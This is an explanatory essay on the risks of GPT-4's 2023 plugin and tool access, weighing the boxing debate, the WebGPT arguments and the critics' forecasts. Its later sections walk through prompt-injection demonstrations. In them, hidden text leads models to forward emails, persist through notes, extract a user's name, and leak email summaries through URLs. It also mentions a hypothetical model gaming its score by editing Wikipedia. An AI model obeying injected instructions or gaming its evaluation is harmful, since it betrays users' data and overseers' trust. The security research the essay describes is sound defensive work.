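# Did the quiet aftermath of GPT-4's 2023 tool access show that it added little risk?

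## What was GPT-4 connected to in 2023?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI gave paying subscribers a stronger model, GPT-4. Nine days later it began connecting ChatGPT to the web, to a programming environment and to other companies' services. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI found this reckless. Others took the low-added-risk view, that connecting GPT-4 to tools added little risk to what already existed. No known catastrophe followed. How much that quiet aftermath proves depends a good deal on which model had which tools, when, and under what restrictions.

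A language model by itself can only produce text. OpenAI acknowledged this in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), adding that the text may contain useful instructions but something else has to carry them out. If a model writes "book the 9.40 to Boston", a person or a program still has to book the ticket. In ordinary use of the early ChatGPT, a person read the reply and decided what to do about it. Tool access hands some of that work to software. A program takes what the model has written, fetches a page, runs code or sends a request to another company, and returns the result to the model as text.

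Developers could already connect OpenAI's models to tools themselves. OpenAI sold access to its models through an application programming interface (API), so a developer's program could send a model some text and get the continuation back. The program could then pass that continuation to a search engine or a mail server. Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, mentions an earlier experiment, a simple Python program that let a model choose among several tools, and calls the general trick "surprisingly easy". API access to GPT-4 was scarcer, since OpenAI kept a waitlist and was still inviting people off it in June.

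GPT-4 had also been connected to the live web before the launch. On the day OpenAI announced the model, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing search chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks, as GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* reported. The chatbot combined the model with current search data to answer questions, according to Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced*.

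### How a plugin worked

A plugin let ChatGPT call an outside service. To make one, a developer published two files. The first, called the manifest, gave the plugin's name, a contact address and a description in ordinary English of what the plugin was for. The second used a standard machine-readable format to list the requests the service's API would accept and the information each request needed.

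OpenAI then put a compact version of this material into the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. Users did not see this version. According to OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, the model might then choose to call the plugin if the user's question seemed relevant. In *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work*, Cardoso (2023) called the scheme very simple, at least conceptually. In *How are the `ai-plugin.json` and OpenAPI spec converted*, a developer's notes on the process, Brian found that the English description alone could run to 8,000 characters, which left a fair amount of room for instructions. Users could have three plugins active at a time.

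For example, Willison built a plugin the day after the launch. It connected ChatGPT to a public database about Datasette, Willison's open-source software for putting data online.

1. Willison asked ChatGPT which Datasette add-ons were the most popular.
2. The model, with the plugin's description in its prompt, wrote a database query: take the table of add-ons, sort it by the number of stars that users had given each one, return the top five.
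3. ChatGPT sent the query to the Datasette website, which returned five records. The first had 84 stars.
4. The model read the records and wrote a normal reply.

Willison did not write any code to turn English questions into queries. The description specified which dialect of the query language to use and which commands to avoid, and the model wrote the queries itself, but it was unreliable. In early trials it kept trying a command that the database did not support. Willison kept adding sterner warnings to the description, though he later suspected that ChatGPT was not re-reading it. More seriously, the model sometimes invented answers after it had looked up the real ones, perhaps because ChatGPT was cutting long results short and the model was making up the missing part.

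Whatever a service or web page returns is added to the text the model processes, and a language model has no reliable way to tell information from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, which the model then follows as if they came from its user. Such an attack can make a chatbot without tools write something foolish or false, and it can also make a chatbot with email access send messages the user didn't ask for.

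### The launch of 23 March 2023

Twelve outside organisations supplied the first plugins. Most offered ordinary consumer services: Expedia and KAYAK for travel, OpenTable for restaurants, Instacart for groceries, Klarna and Shopify for shopping. Wolfram offered mathematical computation. The others were FiscalNote, Milo, Slack, Speak and Zapier. Zapier gave ChatGPT the widest access of the twelve because it links other applications together. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* named Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello among the programs that ChatGPT could reach through Zapier.

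OpenAI ran two plugins of its own, a text-based web browser and a code interpreter. The code interpreter let the model write and run Python programs, which could use files the user had uploaded. OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin that organisations could use to let ChatGPT search their own documents.

At first, OpenAI opened the plugins only to a small number of developers and subscribers from a waitlist, and said it would widen access as it learned more. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called plugins "very experimental".

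OpenAI restricted each tool differently. It limited the browser to GET requests, which fetch pages, so the browser could not submit forms, the usual way to buy something or post a comment. OpenAI said this reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Even a GET request can send information to a site's operator in the page's address. The browser searched through Microsoft's Bing, which filtered problematic content, and ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep code from affecting anything outside it. Programs in the sandbox had no internet connection and limited computing resources. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

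Third-party plugins had looser limits because much of their purpose was to do things for the user. OpenAI described them as taking "safe, constrained actions" at the user's explicit request. Its documentation told developers to build in a confirmation step for POST requests, which send data to a service and can change something there. The ban on submitting forms therefore applied to OpenAI's browser, not to ChatGPT as a whole. A user who wanted transactions could turn on a plugin that offered them, and the check on those transactions was the user's own click to confirm.

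Before the launch, OpenAI had internal and external red teams attack the system to find its weaknesses. They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information that users sent them. OpenAI said these findings shaped its restrictions and its decision to go slowly. In the announcement, it gave no figures for how often the attacks worked and did not report whether they still worked with the safeguards on. OpenAI therefore knew of the main kinds of attack before any outside user had a plugin, and it wrote of "significant new risks".

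### From alpha to retirement

The ChatGPT dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The June entry is from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), and the two 2024 entries are from *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 reaches ChatGPT Plus, the paid version |
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins, browser and code interpreter open to a small alpha group |
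| 12 May 2023 | Browsing and third-party plugins start to reach all Plus subscribers, as a beta |
| 13 June 2023 | Developers get function calling through the API |
| 3 July 2023 | OpenAI temporarily withdraws browsing |
| 6 July 2023 | The code interpreter starts to reach all Plus subscribers |
| 27 September 2023 | Browsing starts to return |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT |
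| 19 March 2024 | Users can no longer install plugins or start conversations with them |
| 9 April 2024 | Existing plugin conversations end |

Access grew quickly in May. The Independent reported that the beta started with more than 70 third-party plugins and was open to anyone who paid $20 a month. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, estimated that there were about two million Plus subscribers when the code interpreter reached them in July.

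Function calling brought much the same mechanism to developers. A developer describes functions to the model, such as one that sends an email or looks up the weather, and the model can reply with a structured request to use one. As Willison (2023) explained that day, the developer's own code, not the model, runs the function and passes the result back. Developers had already been getting models to make such requests with careful prompts, but OpenAI had now trained versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to do it more reliably. In the post announcing the feature, OpenAI warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could direct a model to take unintended actions, and cited a published demonstration. It advised developers to use only tools they trusted and to ask the user before any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

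OpenAI ended plugins for commercial reasons, as far as anyone has said publicly. Developers had built thousands of them, but Altman had said in an interview that they lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins*. OpenAI's message ending the beta, which KnowTechie reproduced, cited the adoption of GPTs. Tool access continued in GPTs, which kept browsing and the code interpreter and could also call outside services.

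### Which model was it?

Third-party plugins probably did not run on GPT-4 for the first seven weeks after their March launch, although people usually remember that launch as the moment when OpenAI gave GPT-4 tools. OpenAI did not name the model in its announcement, and its release notes mentioned only "an experimental model". Users with early access doubted that it was GPT-4. In April, *what chatgpt version do openai plugins use, please?* (Olga, 2023) raised the question on the developer forum, and the replies favoured GPT-3.5, based on the label "text-davinci-002-plugins" and the model's performance. In *Why plugin's based chatgpt is only chatgpt3 ,not chatgpt4 ,not even chatgpt3.5*, another user reported that ChatGPT itself had said it belonged to the GPT-3 family. That answer is weak evidence, and the label is better, because models are often wrong about their own version.

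The best evidence that plugins ran on GPT-4 is the complaints when the model changed. Around the time of the May beta, developers in the thread *Plugin only works with gpt-4?* found that their plugins had stopped working with GPT-3.5. "Yesterday there was only GPT-3.5, and today there is only GPT-4," one wrote. They were unhappy with the change because GPT-4 was limited to 25 messages every three hours. A later reply confirmed that plugins then used only GPT-4, and O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins* describes the wider release the same way.

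Browsing moved to GPT-4 more gradually. It began on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI added a GPT-4 version while the feature was still in alpha, according to Landian.News' *OpenAI Debuts Web Browsing (GPT-4) Alpha Mode, Expanding ChatGPT's Online Query Capabilities*. GPT-4 was not clearly better at browsing. Detlaf, in *GPT-4 Browsing Mode*, needed three attempts to get it to read the front page of a website and found it considerably slower than GPT-3.5. Subscribers who lost the GPT-3.5 option in May made the same complaint in *Please Revert Decision To Make Plugins GPT-4 Only*. The code interpreter released to all subscribers in July used GPT-4, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Code Interpreter*, but it is less clear which model earlier testers had.

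Some Bing users had GPT-4 with tools from February 2023, a few ChatGPT subscribers had it during the spring, and ChatGPT subscribers in general had it from mid-May. An uneventful April is evidence mostly about a weaker model used by a small group.

### Boxing

Much of the alarm makes sense only against the older idea of boxing, which means keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world so that it can do little harm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied one version, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and concluded that even this design presents considerable challenges. One worry is that the system might persuade someone to release it. In the AI-box experiment, a game associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and described in the forum wiki entry *AI boxing containment*, one person plays the boxed AI and converses by text with another,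 who plays a gatekeeper able to release it. The debate was largely about whether boxing would work. Few of its participants had planned for a developer that would connect its newest models to the internet as a product feature, with a grocery-delivery company among the partners.

To people who had followed that argument, the launch seemed to end boxing before anyone had seriously tried it. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in a podcast that spring that developers were violating every reasonable safety norm. The forum post *Summary: The case for halting AI development* lists internet access for the most advanced systems among the violations and gives Bing's chatbot as an example. *ChatGPT Plugins: the Beginning of the End*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that GPT-4 might not be dangerous enough to matter. It warned about later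 models, which would arrive in a world where businesses already depended on AI systems that act on their own and there was "no way back".

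## What did each side predict?

People who thought the 2023 plugin launch added little risk gave at least three reasons, and a quiet year bears on each differently. Some pointed out that developers could already connect OpenAI's models to anything they liked. Others thought the model was too weak to do much damage, even with tools. A third group argued that access matters much less than capability, because a model clever enough to be dangerous online would probably be dangerous offline too. Only the argument about developers began as a response to plugins. The other two come from debates in 2021 and 2022 about WebGPT, an OpenAI research system that gave a web browser to GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Anyone who uses them to defend the 2023 launch is extending them to a stronger model with more tools.

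The critics' predictions were just as mixed. Most of the specific harms they named were things like leaked data and misused bank accounts, and their worst fears were usually about models that did not exist yet.

### Developers could already do it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued within a week of the launch that plugins added little risk. He mocked OpenAI's safety measures at length and described Zapier as a way of giving ChatGPT free use of all one's private accounts. But a developer could already write a Python program that repeatedly sent GPT-4's output to any service and fed the result back to the model. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, he reasoned, the danger had arrived with API access, and plugins only saved people some effort.

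The day after the launch, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), also thought it odd that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety but had partnered with Zapier, which let the same chatbot take more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 applications. Someone replied by asking what plugins enabled that the API did not.

In March 2023, most developers could not "already" build what Mowshowitz described with GPT-4, because OpenAI was still limiting API access to it. But third-party plugins probably ran on GPT-3.5 at first, and developers could easily access that model. The argument is therefore somewhat stronger for GPT-3.5, which people probably got, than for GPT-4, which they thought they were getting.

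Mowshowitz's argument about plugins is also conditional, which makes it odd to test against events. Suppose a hobbyist had connected GPT-4 to a mail server through the API in 2023 and the program had done something terrible. That would have supported his argument, since the harm would have come through a route that existed before plugins, and he never said that route was safe. Evidence against his argument would be serious harm through plugins that home-made connections would not have caused anyway.

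Mowshowitz named four ways in which plugins might add risk after all:

- Tools become easier to use. People who cannot program can turn on a plugin, and they may trust it more because it is the default.
- Tools become easier to build, and more worth building, because there are now users waiting for them.
- Everyone gets into bad habits.
- OpenAI might train the model to use plugins, which would work better than explaining each tool in a prompt.

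These mostly change how many people have a connected model. None of them, except perhaps the training, makes the model capable of anything worse than before. As a crude formula, expected harm per month is N × p × h, where N is the number of people using a connected model, p is each person's chance of an incident that month, and h is the average damage per incident. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 10,000 and 5,000 people have home-made tools. They would suffer an average of one incident every two months. Two million people, roughly the number of Plus subscribers in July 2023, would suffer 200 a month if they all used plugins. The worst possible incident could be the same in both cases.

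One could reasonably argue that p would fall, because a hobbyist's script may have no safeguards, whereas OpenAI limited its browser and told plugin developers to ask users for confirmation. A reader of Mowshowitz's post gave a reason to think p might rise instead. The reader argued that people who have to work out for themselves how to connect a model to their email have time to wonder why nobody offers this as a product, and will either stop or take great care. When OpenAI offers it with a button, the reader thought, people assume that somebody clever has thought it through, so the users that plugins add would be less careful. Nobody at the time had the numbers to settle whether p would rise or fall.

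The fourth exception, training, was a late addition. Mowshowitz had at first assumed that OpenAI was just putting clever instructions in the prompt, and another reader called the post "straight misinformation" for it. The reader argued, roughly, that a developer who uses the API can only describe a tool in words, which takes up space in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can work with at one time. Some plugin descriptions ran to more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), about an eighth of the standard GPT-4 window. Worse, a model that misunderstands the description will make the same mistake every time, because it does not learn from use. Only OpenAI could fix this, by adjusting the model itself.

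There was decent evidence that OpenAI had trained the model to use plugins. Its announcement mentioned an experimental model that could determine when and how to use them. Stephen Wolfram, whose company supplied one of the first twelve plugins, wrote that ChatGPT had learned in the last part of its training when to consult something outside itself. The reader went further, saying that OpenAI was refining the model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, but conceded when pressed that this was an inference. The reader also seems to have overestimated what training replaced. OpenAI still put a description of each active plugin into the prompt, and Willison's plugin kept trying a database command that did not exist.

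Mowshowitz accepted the correction and changed the post to call plugins "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives", since they saved space and avoided confusion. He still doubted that they were a large fundamental shift from what a determined developer could manage with enough tinkering, but he called the change in user experience and practical impact "huge".

The best-known argument that plugins added little came from someone who thought they would change a great deal in practice. It supports the low-added-risk view for the worst thing a connected model could do, but barely supports it for ordinary harms, which depend on the number of users. The training advantage of plugins was also short-lived. Twelve weeks after the plugin launch, OpenAI gave API developers models trained to call functions. The gap between plugins and developers' own tools was then small again, but only because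 OpenAI had improved what developers could build.

### The model was too weak

OpenAI's researchers built WebGPT in 2021 to see whether a language model would answer questions more accurately if it could look things up. They trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, where it could search, follow links, scroll and quote what it found. Their paper includes three paragraphs on the risks of giving a model live access to the web.

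The WebGPT paper gave an edit to Wikipedia as an example of what might go wrong. People judged WebGPT's answers partly by the references it gave, so a model that could fill in forms might write its own supporting evidence into an article and then cite it. Even if no one taught the model to do this, training would make it more likely to repeat the trick if it discovered it during reinforcement learning and got a better score.

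The researchers thought the risk of WebGPT exploiting such side effects was "very low". The browser only let the model send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it could not directly edit anything. A sufficiently capable system might find a way around that limit, but GPT-3 seemed far from capable enough. The researchers did not expect the risk to stay that low, and wrote that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as models became more capable, even during training. As one precaution, they suggested tripwire tests, which would catch a model exploiting its environment early on.

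"Very low" described only the risk that the model would exploit its ability to change things in the world, so it was not a general finding that browsing is safe. In the same paper, the researchers worried that people would trust WebGPT too much when it was wrong, because citations made its answers look authoritative.

Their point about restricted access was also a little weaker than it looked. The browser followed links with GET requests, which by convention change nothing, but many websites ignore the convention. When the paper came out, a commenter on LessWrong noted that browsers had largely stopped loading links in advance because it had caused users to log themselves out, delete files and ban people by accident. A model following links could do the same without filling in a form.

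By 2023 most of that restriction was gone, because OpenAI kept it for its own browser but not for third-party plugins. Applying the judgment of "very low" risk from WebGPT to ChatGPT with plugins therefore depends almost entirely on the model being weak, and the model was now stronger. Under the researchers' own rule, OpenAI should have given the public more proof in 2023 than in 2021, but it published no figures on whether its restrictions worked. The researchers had never specified how much proof would be enough, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

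Some people made the point about weakness more boldly. When a LessWrong reader asked whether WebGPT meant that GPT-3 was now out of the box, someone answered that there was nothing to let out, because OpenAI had no artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever a human mind can. In the replies to davidad, someone argued that GPT-4 was not an agent and had no goals. This person accepted that giving it control over things could be dangerous in the way a self-driving car is dangerous, but said the dangers did not include taking over the world "and never will (with this type of model)". Someone else objected that a model without goals of its own can still play a character who has some, and that Bing's chatbot, which had the same design, had recently threatened to expose a user's personal information.

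In the WebGPT paper, the researchers judged one particular model and expected someone to make a new judgment for the next. The person replying to davidad said "never", which is a claim about every future model of the same general type. A year without trouble from GPT-4 is only slight evidence for that claim.

### Access matters little beside capability

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, defended it on different grounds in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Some people had complained that the research let AI out of the box. Hilton took the complaint seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that AI needs less access to the outside world to do harm as it becomes more capable, so a restriction must be very tight to give a meaningful safety benefit. He thought the burden of such tight restrictions on researchers outweighed that benefit.

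It helps to set this out more exactly. Write C for a model's capability and a(C) for the smallest amount of outside access with which that model could do serious harm. Hilton's premise is that a(C) falls as C rises. Now compare a model that can only exchange text with people and a model that can also use the web. There are three possibilities:

- If a(C) is more than the web provides, the model is too weak to do serious harm in either case, and taking away the web achieves nothing.
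- If a(C) is no more than a text conversation provides, the model is dangerous in either case, since it can work through the people who read it, and taking away the web again achieves nothing.
- If a(C) lies in between, the web makes the difference, and boxing works.

The dispute is about how wide that middle range is and how long AI will stay in it. Hilton described a possible period in which AI could do serious damage but could not yet escape from a sandbox, when bad precedents might make things worse. He did not find this argument persuasive but said he would like to hear a better version. He drew one "bright line" at training models to do tasks that require real-world side effects, and recommended careful thought before anyone crossed it. WebGPT had not crossed that line. Plugins at least came close, since OpenAI had trained a model to use tools and some of those tools were built to send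 messages and place orders.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped suggest the WebGPT project, went further in a LessWrong discussion later in 2022. He wrote that an AI smart enough to be a risk with internet access could very likely cause risk without it. He was replying to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had called reinforcement learning on the internet about the worst direction AI could take. Christiano and Hilton both had a stake in WebGPT, though Christiano said he had advised the team on this question early on and would have given the same answer without hindsight.

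Christiano argued that a developer can get the same amount of useful work from a cleverer model with few tools or a less clever model with more of them. He thought most of the catastrophic risk came from cleverness, because it produces models that pursue goals in ways humans do not understand, or that behave well only while it suits them. On that assumption, the less clever model with web access is the safer choice. Boxing the cleverer model adds only "a tiny bit of safety" and has large drawbacks, and the model would still be catastrophic if it leaked.

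He wrote that the story would be very different if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. This was a threshold rather than an estimate, but it is about the only figure anyone attached to the added risk of connecting a model to the web. It is also a share of an unknown total. If, for illustration, OpenAI's work carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, 0.1% of that would be 1 in 20,000. It would be reasonable to call that risk small beside the total, or to call it far too large for a research project.

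Habryka doubted that restrictions help only when they are very tight. He replied that a model without web access also has a harder time learning how the world works and how to manipulate people, so even loose restrictions should provide some safety. If he is right, the benefit of boxing increases gradually as restrictions tighten. Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about the norms that such research sets. Christiano granted that an impressive demonstration might attract more interest and money to the field. He could imagine that effect making the publication of WebGPT harmful on balance, but he did not think it was.

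The argument has two gaps as a defence of the 2023 launch. First, Christiano was recommending tools for weaker models as an alternative to building stronger ones, but by mid-May OpenAI was offering tools with the strongest model it had released, and it went on to build stronger ones. Second, the argument concerns a model that does harm of its own accord, so it barely applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks the model into doing harm. Even a rather stupid chatbot can be tricked into forwarding a user's email to a stranger if it has access to the inbox, while a clever one without access cannot. For attacks of that kind the middle range is wide, and the models of 2023 were well within it.

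### What the critics feared from plugins themselves

The critics' most definite prediction was that there would be security failures. Before the launch, researchers had published demonstrations in which hidden text gave an attacker remote control of a chatbot, leaked a user's data, or persisted from one session to the next. Critics who cited this work only had to predict that people would do to plugins what researchers had done to similar systems.

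*AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, combined this with a worry about misuse. Models that had needed a person to act on their text could now take "increasingly risky actions without human oversight". GPT-4 could provide information on making bombs and biological weapons and on buying ransomware, and users knew many ways around its refusals. With tool access, it might now carry out some of the steps itself. The newsletter also cited an OpenAI co-founder's earlier statement that the company would treat POST requests with much more caution.

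The phrase "without human oversight" was too strong for March 2023, because OpenAI's documentation told developers to ask users for confirmation before a plugin changed anything. But OpenAI relied on outside developers to build that step and on users to read what they were confirming. The forecast was about where this arrangement would lead, and it did not depend on the model improving.

The Center for AI Safety also pointed out that other models could use the plugins developers were building for ChatGPT, because any program could pass a plugin's published description to any model. It asked what would happen when GPT-4chan, a model that a programmer had trained on posts from an online forum notorious for abuse, gained access to them. Mowshowitz had noted that people had already got plugins working with Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, but he took this as more evidence that plugins did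 not change what models were fundamentally able to do. He and the nonprofit agreed about the facts here but disagreed about whether making an existing ability easy for everyone to use counts as a new risk.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, was one of about 50 outside experts whom OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 before its release. The Financial Times spoke to more than a dozen of them in April. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team* that they shared a concern about connecting language models to outside sources through plugins. Hendrycks said plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could post someone's private information online, access their bank account or send the police to their house. He wanted much more robust safety evaluations first. He did not say how likely any of these events was. Each is a recognisable event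 that might happen to one person, rather than the kind of catastrophe that concerns people who worry about human extinction.

Others expected trouble to come slowly. One LessWrong commenter compared plugins to internet-connected light bulbs, which looked harmless until hackers worked out how to use thousands of them to knock websites offline. The commenter argued that insecure systems become more dangerous over time as people with bad intentions find new uses for them. Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, told Murgia that the risks would grow as more people used the technology. Nobody was counting incidents at the time, and she proposed a public ledger like those that exist for consumer fraud. Both forecasts are consistent with few incidents early on.

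Forecasts of serious harm from GPT-4 in particular were rarer, and the most concrete came from Andrew White, a chemist at the University of Rochester and another of the testers. White connected an early version of GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He then used it to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and to find a place to have it made. White told Murgia that there was a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry" and that the risk already existed. OpenAI used the findings to keep such results out of the public version.

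The case offers some support to both sides. White connected the model to tools himself months before ChatGPT had plugins, as Mowshowitz said a developer could. But his work also undermines the idea that GPT-4 was too weak to matter, if "matter" includes helping a trained chemist who means harm. The model sped up work for which White supplied the purpose and the expertise. He feared what a person could do with a better tool, which neither the WebGPT researchers nor Christiano had been arguing about.

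A few people were alarmed about the model itself. One LessWrong commenter called the launch insane and listed what ChatGPT could now do: read the internet, open private files, write and run code, and make purchases. They wrote that incompetence would be enough to make it a serious risk, even if it became no more malicious or independent. They estimated that the model made things up 15% of the time and guessed that it made moral misjudgements about as often. Elsewhere they feared something worse, that OpenAI was trying to build AGI and release it to see what happened. They did not say that GPT-4 was such a system or when one would arrive. Within a year, they had gone from guessing that AGI was "10-15 years" away to having no idea.

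### What they feared from later systems

Many critics did not think GPT-4 itself was the problem. Habryka said explicitly that he did not think connecting its predecessor, GPT-3, to the internet was risky at its level of capability at the time. His objection was that if WebGPT led more people to train models by letting them act on the web, stronger models would do damage later. The lack of harm from a current model does not refute critics who said in advance that it was safe.

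The Center for AI Safety made a similar argument alongside its short-term warnings, saying that plugins set "a risky precedent for future systems". It noted that boxing, or isolating an AI from the outside world, was a prominent proposal for controlling advanced AI, and that OpenAI was now doing the opposite. It expected competition to make this worse, and pointed out that Anthropic had connected its own model to Zapier about a week after OpenAI's announcement. The LessWrong writer who saw "no way back" also thought that the next few versions of the language model, with the right combination of plugins, could be enough to produce an agent capable of catastrophe.

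These forecasts conflict with Hilton's and Christiano's about what people do after small failures, a disagreement that events could in principle settle. Hilton thought that research like WebGPT would reveal risks while the stakes were still low and help institutions learn to deal with them. Christiano expected that if a successor to WebGPT found ways to cheat during training, the example would teach researchers a lot while doing almost no harm. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post hoped that plugins would teach similar lessons, and wanted the models to break while the stakes were low.

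Another commenter expected the opposite, arguing that OpenAI already knew as much about the risks as the public was ever likely to learn and was going ahead anyway. The commenter thought that people get used to even quite bad things, so if AI brought only somewhat more of the annoyances they already had, they might conclude that the danger was small. The list of annoyances began with privacy breaches and petty vandalism and went on, with some sarcasm, to ransomware, attacks on infrastructure and the sudden breakdown of systems that large numbers of people depend on.

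This was a forecast about how people would interpret a record like the one that followed. It is hard to test, because someone who holds it can treat both calm and moderate harm as evidence that people are falsely reassured. But it would be wrong if minor harms led the public or governments to insist on restrictions that stayed in place.

### Were there any dated predictions of catastrophe?

None of these critics predicted that GPT-4 with plugins would cause a catastrophe by a particular date, or gave a probability that it would. The closest prediction is the warning about the next few versions of the language model. It is about GPT-4's successors, its timeframe is in releases rather than months, and its claim is only that a few releases "could" be enough.

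People did give numbers and dates for what they thought others would build, though not for what harm would follow. Someone replying to davidad doubted that the sandbox would stay separated from the internet, since some of Zapier's actions must come close to running code, and gave a 40% chance that somebody would build a workaround within a couple of weeks. The alarmed LessWrong commenter predicted that OpenAI would add audio input and output within a month.

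In the same newsletter, the Center for AI Safety did cite a 2022 survey in which 48% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. But that figure is for the total risk from AI over an unstated period, and it doesn't separate out the risk from plugins.

The table below lists the main claims on both sides. Nobody gave a date for most of them, and these are marked in the last column.

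| Claim | What would have refuted it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins were not a large shift from what the API already allowed (Mowshowitz) | Serious harm through plugins that home-made connections would not have caused | No date given; plugins ended in April 2024 |
| WebGPT was very unlikely to exploit side effects of its web access (OpenAI's researchers) | WebGPT changing something online to get a better score | While WebGPT was in use; stronger models needed a new judgment |
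| This type of model will never take over the world (a reply to davidad) | A takeover by such a model | No end date |
| An AI that is a risk with internet access is very likely a risk without it (Christiano; Hilton argued similarly) | Models that did grave harm through the web and could not have done it through text alone | No date given |
| Someone will find a way to run code through Zapier (a reply to davidad, at 40%) | No single outcome can refute a 40% forecast | About 7 April 2023 |
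| Plugins create new openings for misuse and for harm to users (Center for AI Safety; Hendrycks, in Murgia) | Wide use, determined attackers and no successful attacks | "Short-term", with no date |
| People could use GPT-4 for dangerous chemistry (White, in Murgia) | Tests in which the released model gave chemists no useful help | Already true, according to White |
| Tool access sets a dangerous precedent for stronger systems (Habryka; Center for AI Safety) | Much stronger models with tools that developers kept under control without difficulty | No date given |
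| The next few models, with plugins, could produce an agent capable of catastrophe (a LessWrong post) | Strictly nothing, because of "could"; several generations without such an agent would weaken it | The "next few iterations" |
| Minor harms might reassure the public wrongly (a LessWrong commenter) | Minor harms that led to lasting restrictions | No date given |

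## What went wrong after the launches?

Between March 2023 and April 2024, when the last plugin conversations ended, security researchers repeatedly got ChatGPT and similar systems to act against their users. Fewer problems are known to have affected anyone outside a test, and those were fairly minor. ChatGPT's tools are not known to have caused serious harm in these months, such as a death, a large theft or damage to systems that many people rely on.

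A researcher who steals an email from their own test account has shown that a stranger could do the same to somebody else, but not that anyone did. The problems also had different causes. Some came from connecting a model to tools, some would have happened with a chatbot that only produced text, and some were ordinary web security problems that had little to do with the model.

### Hidden instructions

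Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, attacked a chatbot that they had built themselves before Bing's chatbot or ChatGPT plugins came out. They used the API to connect OpenAI's models, eventually including GPT-4, to tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking people up in an address book and keeping notes. The tools were all mock-ups that returned prepared content, so the model could not reach any real system.

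The researchers then hid instructions in that content. In one test, the model read an email with these instructions and forwarded it to people in the address book. The email could then take over any similar assistant that read it. In another test, the model copied part of the attack into its notes. The researchers reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which restarted the attack.

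The researchers also attacked Bing's chatbot, a real product that ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions for it in pages stored on their own computers, so nobody else would come across them. The chatbot then tried to get a pretend journalist to give a real name and follow a link that would pass the name to the attacker. The researchers had told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and it came up with flattery and a secret online community by itself. Bing let through requests from a page that it would have blocked if a user had typed them.

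Nobody was harmed. The researchers gave examples rather than success rates, and one attack, on a tool that suggests code, worked much less well in larger programs. But tool access clearly caused most of what they showed. If a chatbot can't read web pages or emails, a stranger's text can reach it only if the user pastes it in.

The email attack ran on a program the researchers had made with the API, which fits Mowshowitz's point that developers could already build dangerous things. But a subscriber who had never heard of prompt injection could put together much the same thing by switching on two plugins.

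Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through Expedia's plugin. A journalist reproduced this for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a line to a copy of one of the site's articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, said the user had mentioned wanting to fly to Hawaii, and began searching for flights without asking.

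Unwanted flight searches are a nuisance at most. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a more serious demonstration, in which Rehberger combined a plugin that read web pages with Zapier's, which could read the user's email. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at a page, it followed hidden instructions in the page's text to find the latest email, summarise it, and send the summary to the attacker as part of a web address.

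OpenAI's rule about confirming changes with the user was little help here, because the attack only read an email and fetched a page. Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that the model could not complete itself, but this protected only Zapier's users. In a talk described in Chaos Computer Club's *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, Rehberger demonstrated a similar flaw in a plugin called Chat with Code that let an attacker alter a user's projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and even make private ones public.

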